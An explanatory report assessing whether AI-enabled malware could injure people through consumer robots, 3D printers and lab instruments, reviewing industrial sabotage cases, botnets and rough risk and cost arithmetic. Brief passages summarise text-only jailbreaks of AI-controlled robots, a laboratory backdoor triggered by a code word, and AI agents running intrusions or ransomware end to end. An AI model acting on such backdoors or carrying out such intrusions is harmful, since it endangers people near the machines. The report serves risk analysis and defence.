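# Could AI-enabled malware cause physical harm through consumer robots, 3D printers and laboratory equipment?

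## What is the threat, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

AI-enabled malware is malicious software that an AI model helped write, that an AI model operates remotely, or that calls an AI model for instructions while it runs. Most malware, AI-enabled or not, steals data, locks files for ransom or hijacks a computer's internet connection. The threat considered here is that AI-enabled malware could get into a machine that moves, heats or dispenses, and make it injure someone or damage property.

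Four groups of machines matter. Home and service robots include vacuums, lawnmowers and companion robots. Humanoids and robot dogs walk, and some can lift and grip. 3D printers melt plastic at a nozzle, usually at about 200 °C or more, and often stand beside laser cutters and computer-controlled mills. Networked laboratory instruments spin, warm, shake or pipette samples, sometimes overnight with nobody in the room. In all of them, a networked computer controls how far a motor turns or how hot a heater gets.

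Nobody has publicly documented a case of AI-enabled malware causing physical harm through any of these machines. For humanoids, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) wrote in *SoK*, a survey from August of that year, that "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks have targeted humanoids to date". That statement is now more than a year old. They searched academic databases rather than incident reports, kept 89 of the 530 papers they found, and left out simpler robots. A month later, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) repeated the finding in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* and called the threats "largely hypothetical", even though his firm, Alias Robotics, sells protection for robots. He worried that researchers were classifying attacks that none of them had seen.

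Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) calls a major incident involving robots "almost certain" within ten years, and treats the stranger who shouted slurs through people's Ecovacs robot vacuums as an early sign. But the forecast covers much more than injuries. It would also come true if a factory lost weeks of production or a robot spied on a secret site. Recorded Future also has a commercial interest in the forecast, because it sells intelligence about such threats.

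### How a connected machine works

When the owner of a robot vacuum taps "clean" in a phone app, in many designs the command goes first to the maker's servers, called the cloud back end, which pass it to the vacuum over the home's internet connection. The same servers usually manage every machine of that model, so a mistake there can affect all of them at once. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports one such mistake.

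The vacuum's firmware, the built-in software that starts the device and runs its hardware, turns the command into wheel movement. An attacker with root access, which is full control over the device's operating system, can often replace or override the firmware. Two checks make that harder. With signed updates, the device installs new firmware only after checking the maker's cryptographic signature. Secure boot does a similar check every time the device starts and blocks software the maker has not approved. When researchers disclose a flaw in any of these parts, it normally gets a CVE, a public identifier that lets owners and makers track it.

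A worm is malware that spreads from device to device without a user's help. A botnet is a large number of compromised devices controlled by one attacker, who typically wants to use their internet connections rather than their motors. Pivoting means using one compromised system, such as an office laptop, to access another that the attacker could not reach from outside.

Engineers distinguish office IT from operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical processes. The classic example is an industrial control system, which includes the controllers, sensors and operator screens that run a plant or utility. The US standards agency NIST defines OT broadly, as programmable systems that monitor or interact directly with the physical environment. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech Technical University's institute CIIRC, argues that a humanoid fits this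 definition exactly and recommends isolating the robot on its own section of the network. A 3D printer also fits the definition, but one at home or in a school usually shares its network with everybody's laptops.

Independent protection means a safety device that works regardless of what the main software does, such as a thermal fuse that cuts power to an overheating heater, or a hard-wired stop button. A temperature limit in the firmware does not count, because anyone who can rewrite the firmware can change the limit. Fortune (2017) reported that the security firm IOActive had remotely broken into the software of an industrial robot arm built to work beside people without a cage and disabled key safety features.

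### Four roles for AI

"AI" can refer to four quite different jobs here, and evidence about one of them proves little about the rest.

The most familiar use of AI in malware is help with writing it. A person asks a model for code, corrects it and releases it, and the finished program may contain no AI. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, concludes that AI changes how the code is written but not how it runs. A heater responds to a dangerous command the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

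A model can also operate an intrusion as an AI agent. It is given tools and a goal, then picks a step, reads the result and picks the next one. The malware it uses may be ordinary. This has already happened outside the laboratory. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts found the attackers' tools fast and successful, but that the tools left conspicuous traces.

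Some malware calls an AI model while it runs. It sends the model a description of what it has found on the device, receives an action and carries it out. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an Android program that chose its taps and swipes this way. Such malware needs a working connection and an open account with an AI provider, so defenders can disrupt it by blocking the connection or getting the account closed. In principle, malware could contain its own model instead, but Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, which reviews cases up to late 2025, found no confirmed example of this.

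In the remaining role, AI directs the robot itself. Many newer robots use the kind of model that powers chatbots to turn a spoken request into a plan of movement, so an attacker may not need malware. Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that he and his colleagues got AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things using text alone. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which computer scientists planted a backdoor in such a model, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret code word. Neither attack fits the usual definition of AI-enabled malware or any of Recorded Future's five types of AI malware, but both are relevant because they offer another way to control the machine. They do not apply to ordinary printers or centrifuges, which follow fixed programs.

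### Six conditions

For AI-enabled malware to hurt someone through one of these machines, six things have to be true together.

1. **Motive.** Someone wants the harm, or wants something else and does not care about the risk. Unit 42 saw no sign of targeting in the AI-linked malware that reached its customers, which fits criminals who spread their tools widely. Such people have little to gain from an injury.
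2. **Entry.** The attacker gets into a home, office or laboratory network, or into a cloud account.
3. **Reach.** The machine accepts commands or connections from that position. A printer that takes its jobs only from a memory card does not.
4. **Control.** The attacker can command movement, heat or dispensing. Access to a robot's camera or its Wi-Fi password is a serious privacy breach, but it does not move an arm.
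5. **Failed protection.** The machine has no independent protection, or the protection does not work.
6. **Exposure.** A person, or something that burns, is in the wrong place at that moment.

Reach is the easiest of these to put numbers on. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises a database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, which a hacker group launched on 2 December with help from the security firm VicOne. Of the 1,134 flaws the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) allow an attack over a network or from nearby, for instance by Bluetooth. Only eight require someone to touch the hardware. The group also judged that 81 of the 255 flaws specific to robots could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a list of proven attacks. These figures count disclosed flaws, not the share of machines in people's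 homes that an attacker could reach today.

Most of the conditions can hold at once. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) reports that a researcher in Germany steered a mower in the United States and nearly ran over a journalist. This was a demonstration that involved no malware and no intent to harm.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that each condition holds with a probability of 0.5. The number is invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all six hold is

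0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

Now suppose something makes two of the six conditions certain. The other four are unchanged, so the chance of harm rises to 1/16, or about 6.3%. Harm is still unlikely, but four times as likely as before.

Raising a condition from probability *p* to certainty multiplies the overall probability of harm by 1/*p*. If entry already succeeds nine times in ten, making it certain raises the total by only 11%, whereas making control certain when it succeeds one time in ten raises the total tenfold. The total can never exceed the probability of the least likely condition. If independent protection had a hypothetical failure rate of one in a thousand and the other five conditions were certain, one attempt in a thousand would cause harm, however capable the attacker's AI became.

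The weak point in this calculation is the word "independent". The conditions affect one another, so each number ought to be the probability of a condition *given* that the earlier ones hold:

P(harm) = P(motive) × P(entry, given motive) × P(reach, given motive and entry) × …

An attacker who takes over a manufacturer's cloud servers may get entry, reach and control all at once. With the invented figures, those three of the six factors become one and the total is again 6.3%, the same fourfold rise, this time because of a manufacturer's design decision and with no AI involved. Modern Robotics describes a similar flaw, since fixed, that let someone with a credential from one Shark vacuum command others. An attacker who gains control can also defeat the protection if it is only a setting in the firmware.

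Harm is less likely when the robots most able to injure people are kept away from them. Barez notes that factories traditionally put powerful robots in cages or behind laser tripwires. Robot vacuums are around people all day but can do very little to them. Humanoids in homes and hospitals would weaken this separation by bringing robots that can injure people closer to them.

Shared control also makes it more likely that many people are injured at once. In another example with invented numbers, there is a 1% chance that within a year someone takes over a maker's servers and sends a dangerous command to 70,000 machines. If each machine then has a one-in-10,000 chance that its protection fails with a person in the way, the expected number of injuries is 0.07. It would be the same if 70,000 unconnected attackers each had a 1% chance of taking over a single machine. But with unconnected attackers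 there would be about a 7% chance of any injury, nearly always just one, whereas with shared servers there is a 1% chance of about seven on the same day.

Researchers know little about the values of these conditional probabilities. Surve and colleagues found that few of the papers they surveyed traced an attack from one part of a robot to another. Most covered only a single component, such as a sensor the attacker had fooled.

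### Which conditions could AI change?

Entry, reach and control all used to require expertise, and robots required an unusual kind because few attackers knew their software and radio links. AI could plausibly matter most by reducing the need for this expertise. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a paper from Alias Robotics with a contributor from IOActive, tested an AI tool that looks for flaws in consumer robots. The tool started with each robot's product name and access to the robot, but no documentation. IOActive (2026) concludes that the barrier it had seen nine years earlier "no longer exists". Both firms make their money from security work. Finding a flaw when one already has access to a robot is also a different task from reaching a robot in a stranger's house, so the result bears more on control than on entry.

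The evidence from real attacks is more mixed for entry. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) finds that attackers use AI mainly to speed up familiar work and rarely for anything novel, though it also reports the first ransomware operation that a model ran from start to finish. Of the 405 AI-linked samples in Unit 42's collection, only 12 turned up on the machines it protects, but the monitoring ended in June 2025, well before the automated intrusions of 2026. Speed alone also matters, because if each attempt takes almost no effort, an attacker can make thousands, and even a 1.6% chance per attempt makes at least one success likely.

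AI has less effect on motive. A model does not make anyone want to hurt people, but it lets someone with a weak or eccentric motive attempt an attack even if they would never have spent months learning how a robot works. Carelessness may matter as much as malice, since an AI agent exploring a network by trial and error could send a command to a machine when the person running the agent does not know what the machine does.

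Of the conditions for harm, attackers' AI affects independent protection least. A thermal fuse opens at its rated temperature whether a person or an AI model sent the command. AI does affect exposure, but through manufacturers, because better models make it worth selling robots for kitchens and hospital wards, where people stand within arm's length.

Defenders have the same tools. Google, for example, uses AI agents to find and repair software flaws. But in robotics, repair lags behind discovery. Modern Robotics reports confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255 robot flaws in the new database, just under half, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Finding flaws faster helps owners only if the manufacturer releases a fix and the machine installs it.

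## Has malware ever destroyed equipment or injured people?

Malware has destroyed equipment in factories and utilities. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which it injured someone by taking over a machine, but patients have come to harm when malware shut down computers that hospitals relied on.

Attacks on industrial control systems are the best available evidence of how hard it is to cause physical damage through a compromised computer. As far as investigators can tell, people carried out the industrial attacks below without AI, except for one small component of an attack in Poland. In the intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, however, the attacker had help from an AI model.

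### Stuxnet and two steelworks

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware designed to damage the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than they expected, even for a model that often broke, and they named Stuxnet as a possible cause. A few weeks before their report, Iran's president had admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The target is therefore well established, but the number of centrifuges destroyed is an estimate.

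Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control systems, spent three years analyzing Stuxnet. *Stuxnet analysis by Langner* (The Langner Group) concludes that its makers had a single target in mind. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attacks. One tampered with the system that protected groups of centrifuges when something went wrong, and the other changed the speed of the rotors. The Langner Group (2013) considers the attack on the protection system more aggressive and better hidden. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) points out that this more complex attack came first, and that the simpler attack on the rotors followed years later and led to Stuxnet's fairly quick discovery.

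Both attacks required close knowledge of one plant. Langner estimated that more than half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding what it did, partly because its makers needed a working copy of the centrifuge installation to test it on. The security firm Symantec traced its development back to 2005, at least four years before the breakages. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed it.

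The attack on a German steel mill is much less well documented. In December 2014 the BSI, Germany's information security office, reported that attackers had entered the mill's office network and then its production systems. According to PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage*, the mill lost control of its blast furnace and the plant was heavily damaged, but no injuries were reported. De Tomas Colatin writes in *Steel mill in Germany (2014)* that so many components failed that staff could not shut the furnace down, and that the German government never disclosed how bad the damage was.

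The BSI said the attackers had detailed knowledge of industrial controls and production processes. It did not name the mill, give a date or say how long the attackers had been in its systems. Waterfall Security (2014), a company that sells industrial security products, translated the whole description and noted how little information it contained. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the attackers meant to wreck the furnace or did it by accident because they only partly understood the systems. If it was an accident, the attack is a precedent for intruders causing physical damage without intending to.

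In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steel companies. It published a video, apparently from a plant's own cameras, in which workers leave an area shortly before a machine spills molten steel and starts a fire. The group said it had taken care to protect people. The head of Khuzestan Steel, one of the three companies, said the attack had failed and production was unaffected. Many analysts suspect Israel, which has not claimed the attack. If the video is genuine, the attackers could control or disrupt heavy equipment and knew when the area was empty, so they could also have chosen a moment when workers were there. How long they prepared is unknown.

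### Blackouts, a safety system and a cold city

Investigators know far more about the attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies for up to six hours. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months and had learned how the control rooms worked. They also disabled some control devices beyond repair, but engineers restored power by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand.

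A year later, malware called Industroyer cut off roughly a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour. In 2019 Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security firm Dragos, inferred from the code that the attackers had also tried to disable devices that protect transmission equipment, so that engineers hurrying to restore power would damage that equipment. He concluded that the attempt failed because of mistakes in the malware. In 2020 the United States charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, over a series of attacks that included both blackouts.

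The 2017 Triton attack came closest to an attack on human life. Attackers put malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the ones that run the process, and they shut it down before it can explode or release poisonous gas. In June and again in August, safety controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant, with no explosion or injuries. Staff treated the first shutdown as an equipment failure, and investigators found the malware only after the second.

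The Triton attackers had apparently been in the company's network since 2014, and they needed to understand one make of safety controller. A physical key on the controllers could have blocked changes, but someone had left it in the wrong position. The attackers could also reach the controllers over a network, so the controllers no longer provided independent protection. It is still unclear whether the attackers wanted an explosion at the time or were preparing the option for later. The United States charged an employee of a Russian state research institute in 2022.

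The malware FrostyGoop interrupted heating in the Ukrainian city of Lviv in January 2024, in sub-zero weather. Accounts of the scale differ. SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City's Residents Without Heating* cites the security firm Dragos, which said the heating company served 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to fix the problem. Ukraine's security service told The Record that just over 600 households lost heat and hot water and that the company restored them quickly. The gap is large, since an apartment building can hold dozens of households, and odd, since CyberScoop reports that Dragos connected the malware to the outage using information from a unit of the same security service.

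Neither account mentions broken equipment. The attackers may have entered the network in April 2023, nine months before the outage, according to BTW Media. They needed to know how the heating controllers would respond to false instructions, but the malware communicated in a standard industrial protocol that plants use worldwide. It was far less specific to one site than Stuxnet was.

### Poland, December 2025

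On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and frost, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national response teams, likened the attacks to arson.

The attackers disabled controllers at the farms, which cut off the grid operators' contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating power. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, the grid would have stayed stable. Some of the controllers supported signed updates, but none of the owners had turned that feature on.

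At the large plant, the attackers tried to erase the company's computers. Security software stopped them after erasing had begun on more than 100 computers, and customers did not lose heat. The first signs of intruders dated from March 2025, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group had been there the whole time. The only sign of AI was at the manufacturing company, where the investigators think a language model wrote one function of a program that destroyed files, not machinery.

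An attack on a second heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 people, came to light later, and there the attackers did stop machinery. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down early in the morning. While the intruder was still in the network, the operators began recovery by resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of the programs. No customer lost heat or power.

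The intruder was exploring the plant's network by 18 December and stopped the turbine only 11 days later. A common weakness in how Polish energy sites connect to grid operators made this possible, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) warns that other countries probably have it too. Stopping a turbine is easier than breaking one, and nothing in the investigation suggests that the intruder knew how to break it.

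CERT Polska's account is unusually well documented, with logs from several sites and confirmation from equipment makers, but there is disagreement about who carried out the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, while the security firms ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Sandworm, the GRU group behind the Ukrainian blackouts.

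### Oldsmar

In the second Polish plant, the staff at first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, and only a wider investigation showed that it was an attack. In Oldsmar, Florida, a mistake may have been taken for an attack. In February 2021 the local sheriff announced that an intruder had taken over a computer at the water treatment plant and raised the dose of sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, more than a hundredfold. An operator saw it happen and reversed the change within minutes. Officials said that the water would have taken at least a day to reach homes and that other checks would have caught the problem.

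In 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager said that an employee had probably caused the change by accident. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. By then, people had cited the incident for two years as proof that a hacker could try to poison a town. Any count of physical attacks is therefore likely to include some accidents, and it is also likely to miss attacks that staff blamed on faulty equipment.

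### Sabotage with little skill

Many of the attacks that came to light in 2026 needed much less knowledge than Stuxnet or Triton. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of incidents since 2024. In the Danish village of Tureby, 450 homes lost water, and the next day a surge in pressure burst underground pipes. The committee that ran the supply had chosen a cheap controller and protected it with a very weak password. At a meatpacking plant near Los Angeles, attackers shut off the refrigeration. More than 900 kilograms of meat spoiled, and an ammonia leak forced workers to evacuate. A fire broke out at a transformer equipment factory in Catalonia after machinery malfunctioned.

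The ammonia leak and the fire could easily have injured someone. These accounts are less certain than those from Poland, because they come from journalists, victims and the attackers themselves, with little published technical evidence. Groups that want publicity also have reason to take credit for ordinary breakdowns.

The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026), which draws on the same investigation, describes volunteers targeting utilities in 20 NATO countries. One of the main groups, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, has links to the GRU. But some of its members left because they thought the GRU gave them too little support, and they helped found a group that focuses on industrial sabotage. Encouragement from a state evidently doesn't guarantee access to its engineers and test equipment.

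Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* likewise describes as low-effort an attack that closed a British power plant for four days. Nozomi sells protection to such plants. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the SANS Institute, a security training company, recorded its largest one-year rise in industrial incidents, though these need not involve damage.

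The autumn's attacks on refrigeration are the most relevant to consumer devices. On the night of 11 October, attackers made fridges and freezers warm up in hundreds of French supermarkets. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, cites reports that they targeted older versions of the software on controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. Xinhua's *plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque visant leurs systèmes frigorifiques* (2026) adds that France's cybersecurity agency found a flaw in Danfoss software.

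The first count was about 400 affected shops. France's finance minister later raised it to about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (James, 2026). Early estimates of the losses were several million euros. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, by the security vendor Sekoia, reports retailers' fears that the total could reach tens of millions.

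Martin (2026) reports in *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* that a second wave of cyberattacks on refrigeration affected businesses in at least 11 countries on the night of 1 November. It also reached cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service through a contractor that supplied the refrigeration. Alarms alerted the staff, who brought some of the equipment back under control and moved the contents of the rest to other sites. The service lost no blood products and found no effect on anyone's health. ABC News' *Cyberattack hits French blood bank site but no blood products were compromised* (2026) reports the same outcome.

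The attackers seem to have prepared for weeks, according to Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026). Nobody seriously disputes that the attacks happened or that food spoiled, but it is unclear who carried them out. On 4 November, Martin reported that no group had claimed them and that Belgium's cybersecurity agency thought the culprits might never be identified. Nine days later, DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) listed claims of responsibility by a pro-Russian group, NoName057(16), as well as a French attribution to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

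### Injuries and deaths

The closest precedent for hurting people by remote control involved no malware. In January 2008, police in the Polish city of Łódź said that a 14-year-old boy had used a home-made transmitter to switch the points on the tram network. Four trams derailed and 12 people were injured. The boy had studied the trams, but he had little money and no government support. He also didn't have to wait for anyone to move into danger, because trams in service carry passengers.

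Malware has harmed people indirectly by interrupting medical care. On 3 June 2024, the ransomware gang Qilin locked the systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. Without quick results, doctors could not match blood for transfusions as usual, and hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. The hospital investigated and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

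In September 2020, ransomware forced Düsseldorf's university hospital to turn away emergency patients. An ambulance took a 78-year-old woman with a life-threatening condition to Wuppertal instead, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. Prosecutors investigated a possible negligent homicide but could not establish that the attack caused her death. They concluded that she had been so ill that she would probably have died anyway. News reports around the world had called it the first death from ransomware. The attackers had apparently meant to hit the university rather than its hospital, and gave up the decryption key when police told them they had hit the hospital.

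The attacks did harm by delaying care at hospitals that depended on computers, so neither gang needed to understand a machine or defeat a safety device. A similar attack on a laboratory that processes urgent samples could hurt patients even if every centrifuge in it were safe. Interrupting a robot vacuum or hobby printer hurts nobody, so to injure someone through most consumer machines, an attacker would have to make the machine do something dangerous.

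### The cost of physical attacks

The older cases offer some reassurance, because they suggest that damaging a machine on purpose takes much more work than breaking into a computer. The attacker has to learn how a particular installation works, test the attack and get past the protection. Stuxnet's makers spent years on this and the Triton intruders spent about three, and a government probably paid for the work in each case. A criminal who wants money can lock files instead, without learning how the machinery works.

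Much of that expense, however, comes from the fact that every plant is different. Consumer machines are identical by the thousand. Anyone can buy one, take it apart at home, ruin it in a test and buy another. The effect on cost is easy to write down. If *F* is the cost of learning the machine and developing the attack, *N* the number of machines it works on, and *c* the extra cost of attacking each one, then

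average cost per machine = *F*/*N* + *c*.

Suppose *F* is $1 million, an invented figure. For a single plant, *N* is 1, so the attacker spends $1 million on one target. For a robot with 50,000 units in use, the development cost is $20 per robot. In practice the figure would be even lower, because a test robot costs far less than a test centrifuge hall.

Mass production does not reduce the initial cost, though. A person with $50,000 cannot start a $1 million project, however many robots it would reach. If AI did enough of the work that makes up *F*, attackers with small budgets could start such projects, and each attacker could then reach many machines because the machines are identical.

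The refrigeration attacks are a fair test of this reasoning, because the controllers were mass-produced and the shops had little in common except the equipment. The attacks support the reply over the original argument. Attackers affected about 7% of a country's supermarkets in one night, with no sign that they had studied any particular shop. They also did not need to know much about refrigeration. Warming a freezer ruins its contents, and running a pump at too high a pressure bursts pipes, so an attacker only has to push an ordinary function too far.

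A 3D printer's heater resembles the freezer in this respect, because it is already hot in normal use. A humanoid robot is different because, to injure someone, it has to move with enough force in the right direction while the person is within reach. Even an attacker who knows the robot thoroughly doesn't know when someone is near it. The robot's camera might show this, but then the attacker has to watch each home separately, or have software do it, which raises *c*. Almost every freezer in the supermarkets had food in it, whereas most robots have nobody within reach most of the time.

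Protection is probably worse in homes than in industry. The Saudi plant had controllers used only to shut it down safely, the Polish plant had operators on duty at seven in the morning, and the French blood service had alarms and spare cold rooms. Few homes have anything comparable. A printer working overnight in a spare room may depend on a single temperature limit in its firmware, and its owner may be asleep. But small machines store far less energy than a blast furnace, and a cheap part can protect some of them.

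The argument from cost applies well to criminals who want money, but less well to the groups that burst pipes in Denmark, because they wanted to cause damage and accepted that people might get hurt. So far they have targeted utilities and food companies, where a single successful attack makes the news.

Identical machines give defenders one advantage, because a manufacturer can write one fix for all of them. However, many of the French shops were still running old software.

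## What have botnets of home devices been used for, and how do they spread?

Criminals and governments have taken over millions of home cameras, routers and TV boxes, and used them almost entirely for their internet connections. Some attackers have disabled the devices. No known botnet has hurt anyone by making a home device move or overheat.

These botnets are the closest thing so far to a mass attack on consumer machines. They leave little doubt that attackers can break into devices in a huge number of homes. It is less clear why those attackers never tried to injure anyone, or whether malware could spread through robots as quickly as it has through cameras.

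### From Mirai to Kimwolf

Botnet operators mostly sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks and residential proxies. A DDoS attack floods a website or network with more traffic than it can handle. A residential proxy sends a customer's traffic through a stranger's home connection, so that the traffic seems to come from that home.

Mirai appeared in August 2016. It spread by itself, trying factory-set passwords on any device it could reach over the internet. Several countries have since restricted such passwords by law. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of the botnet's activity. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, the study found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, peaked at 600,000 in late November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February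 2017. If the infections began with one device and grew at a steady rate in those first hours, their number doubled about every 75 minutes.

The Mirai malware infected devices including home routers, air-quality monitors and security cameras, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. One Mirai attack, on the internet company Dyn, made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unreachable for many Americans. Three young men later pleaded guilty to creating Mirai. Their early targets included companies that hosted servers for the video game Minecraft. One of the men had published the code, and other people have built botnets from it ever since.

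DDoS attacks can have physical effects by accident. In autumn 2016, an attack made the heating controllers of two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland, restart repeatedly, which stopped the heating. There is no sign that the attackers intended this.

In 2017, malware called BrickerBot got into poorly protected devices and deliberately damaged their software so badly that many never worked again. Its creator, who used the name Janit0r, claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices to keep them out of botnets like Mirai. Nobody has verified that number.

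In 2018 researchers at Cisco found malware called VPNFilter on at least 500,000 home and small-office routers and storage devices in 54 countries. It could steal passwords, monitor network traffic for a protocol that industrial controllers use, and make a router unusable on command. The US Justice Department linked VPNFilter to a Russian military hacking group, and the FBI seized a web address the malware depended on before anyone used it to disable routers on a large scale.

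BadBox 2.0 infected cheap Android devices, mainly TV boxes. Google estimated that more than 10 million devices were infected when it sued the unnamed operators in July 2025. CGU (2025), a research site at Claremont Graduate University, lists three ways the malware got onto devices. Some devices left the factory with it, some downloaded it from the attackers' server when first switched on, and others got it when their owners installed an app from an unofficial store. The operators made money from fake clicks on advertisements and from residential proxies.

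The largest DDoS attacks on record came in 2025 and 2026. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, by Yoachimik and Pacheco, estimated that the Aisuru botnet had 1 to 4 million devices, a range that shows how rough such counts are. The record attack in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* reached 31.4 terabits per second, as much traffic as 31,400 gigabit home connections could send at full capacity. Cloudflare sells protection against these attacks, but it also sees a large share of them.

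Kimwolf grew faster than Aisuru. The count in ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025) comes from the Chinese security firm XLab, which also found the malware on tablets. Home routers normally block incoming connections, so most devices behind them are hard to reach from outside. Kimwolf's operators got around this by exploiting a flaw in residential proxy services. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), the flaw let them reach other devices on the same home network as a TV box rented out as a proxy. After the security startup Synthient published its findings, dozens of proxy companies fixed the flaw, and Kimwolf broke up into much smaller botnets.

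For printers and laboratory instruments, that flaw matters more than the size of the attacks. A compromised TV box is on the same network as the household's other connected devices. In January 2026 Krebs on Security also reported that Kimwolf was surprisingly common in government and company networks. Whoever controls such a box is already inside the network and can send commands to any machine there that accepts them from the local network.

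### Have the police made a difference?

On 19 March 2026, the United States seized domains and servers belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, while Canada and Germany acted against the people who ran them. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports that the four botnets comprised more than 3 million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and routers. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa whom prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf.

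In July the FBI seized the domains of NetNut, a proxy company owned by a publicly traded Israeli firm. Krebs on Security (2026) had linked NetNut to a botnet of at least 2 million devices. On 2 November Google announced that it and its partners had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes (*Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet*, 2026). The operation also took down servers belonging to the botnet's customers, so Google expects it to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices.

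The effect of the March seizures is unclear. Cloudflare counted 251 attacks above 1 terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) calls the fall a likely result of the seizures. But Cloudflare had reported that these attacks rose more than sixfold in the second quarter, right after the seizures. The first quarter must therefore have had fewer than 135, and the third-quarter count is nearly double that. Smaller attacks have kept increasing, and new botnets have appeared.

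### Why operators have not tried to cause physical harm

The simplest reason for operators to keep compromised devices working is money. If each compromised camera earned its operator 10 cents a month (an invented figure), a million cameras would bring in $100,000 a month for as long as their owners noticed nothing. Breaking the cameras would earn the operator nothing and end that income.

Botnet operators extort money, usually by threatening a website that a company badly needs. They would have less leverage over the owner of a robot vacuum, who can unplug it if it misbehaves.

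Operators also earn more if they stay unnoticed. In October 2025 Krebs on Security reported that Aisuru's operators were moving from DDoS attacks to renting out proxies, a quieter and more lucrative business. According to US prosecutors, the operators of another botnet, Rapper Bot, made sure never to attack Krebs's site, to avoid attracting police attention. SocksEscort, a discreet proxy business built on 360,000 routers and other devices, ran for 16 years before the US Department of Justice dismantled it, according to Tom's Hardware. If a hacked device started even one house fire, it could bring a much more determined investigation than years of fake clicks on advertisements.

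The variety of hardware is a bigger obstacle to causing physical harm than to building a botnet. Almost any connected device can send traffic, and because most run some version of Linux or Android, one program works on a great many of them with small changes. But most routers and cameras have no part that could hurt anyone, and an attacker who has learned how one printer controls its heater would still have to learn how a lawnmower controls its blades.

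The XCPE botnet is good evidence that these operators care more about making money than about what else they could do with the devices they infect. Krebs on Security reports that the same malware turned up in telehealth devices, which connect patients with doctors remotely. The operators rented out the internet connections of this medical equipment as they did with other devices.

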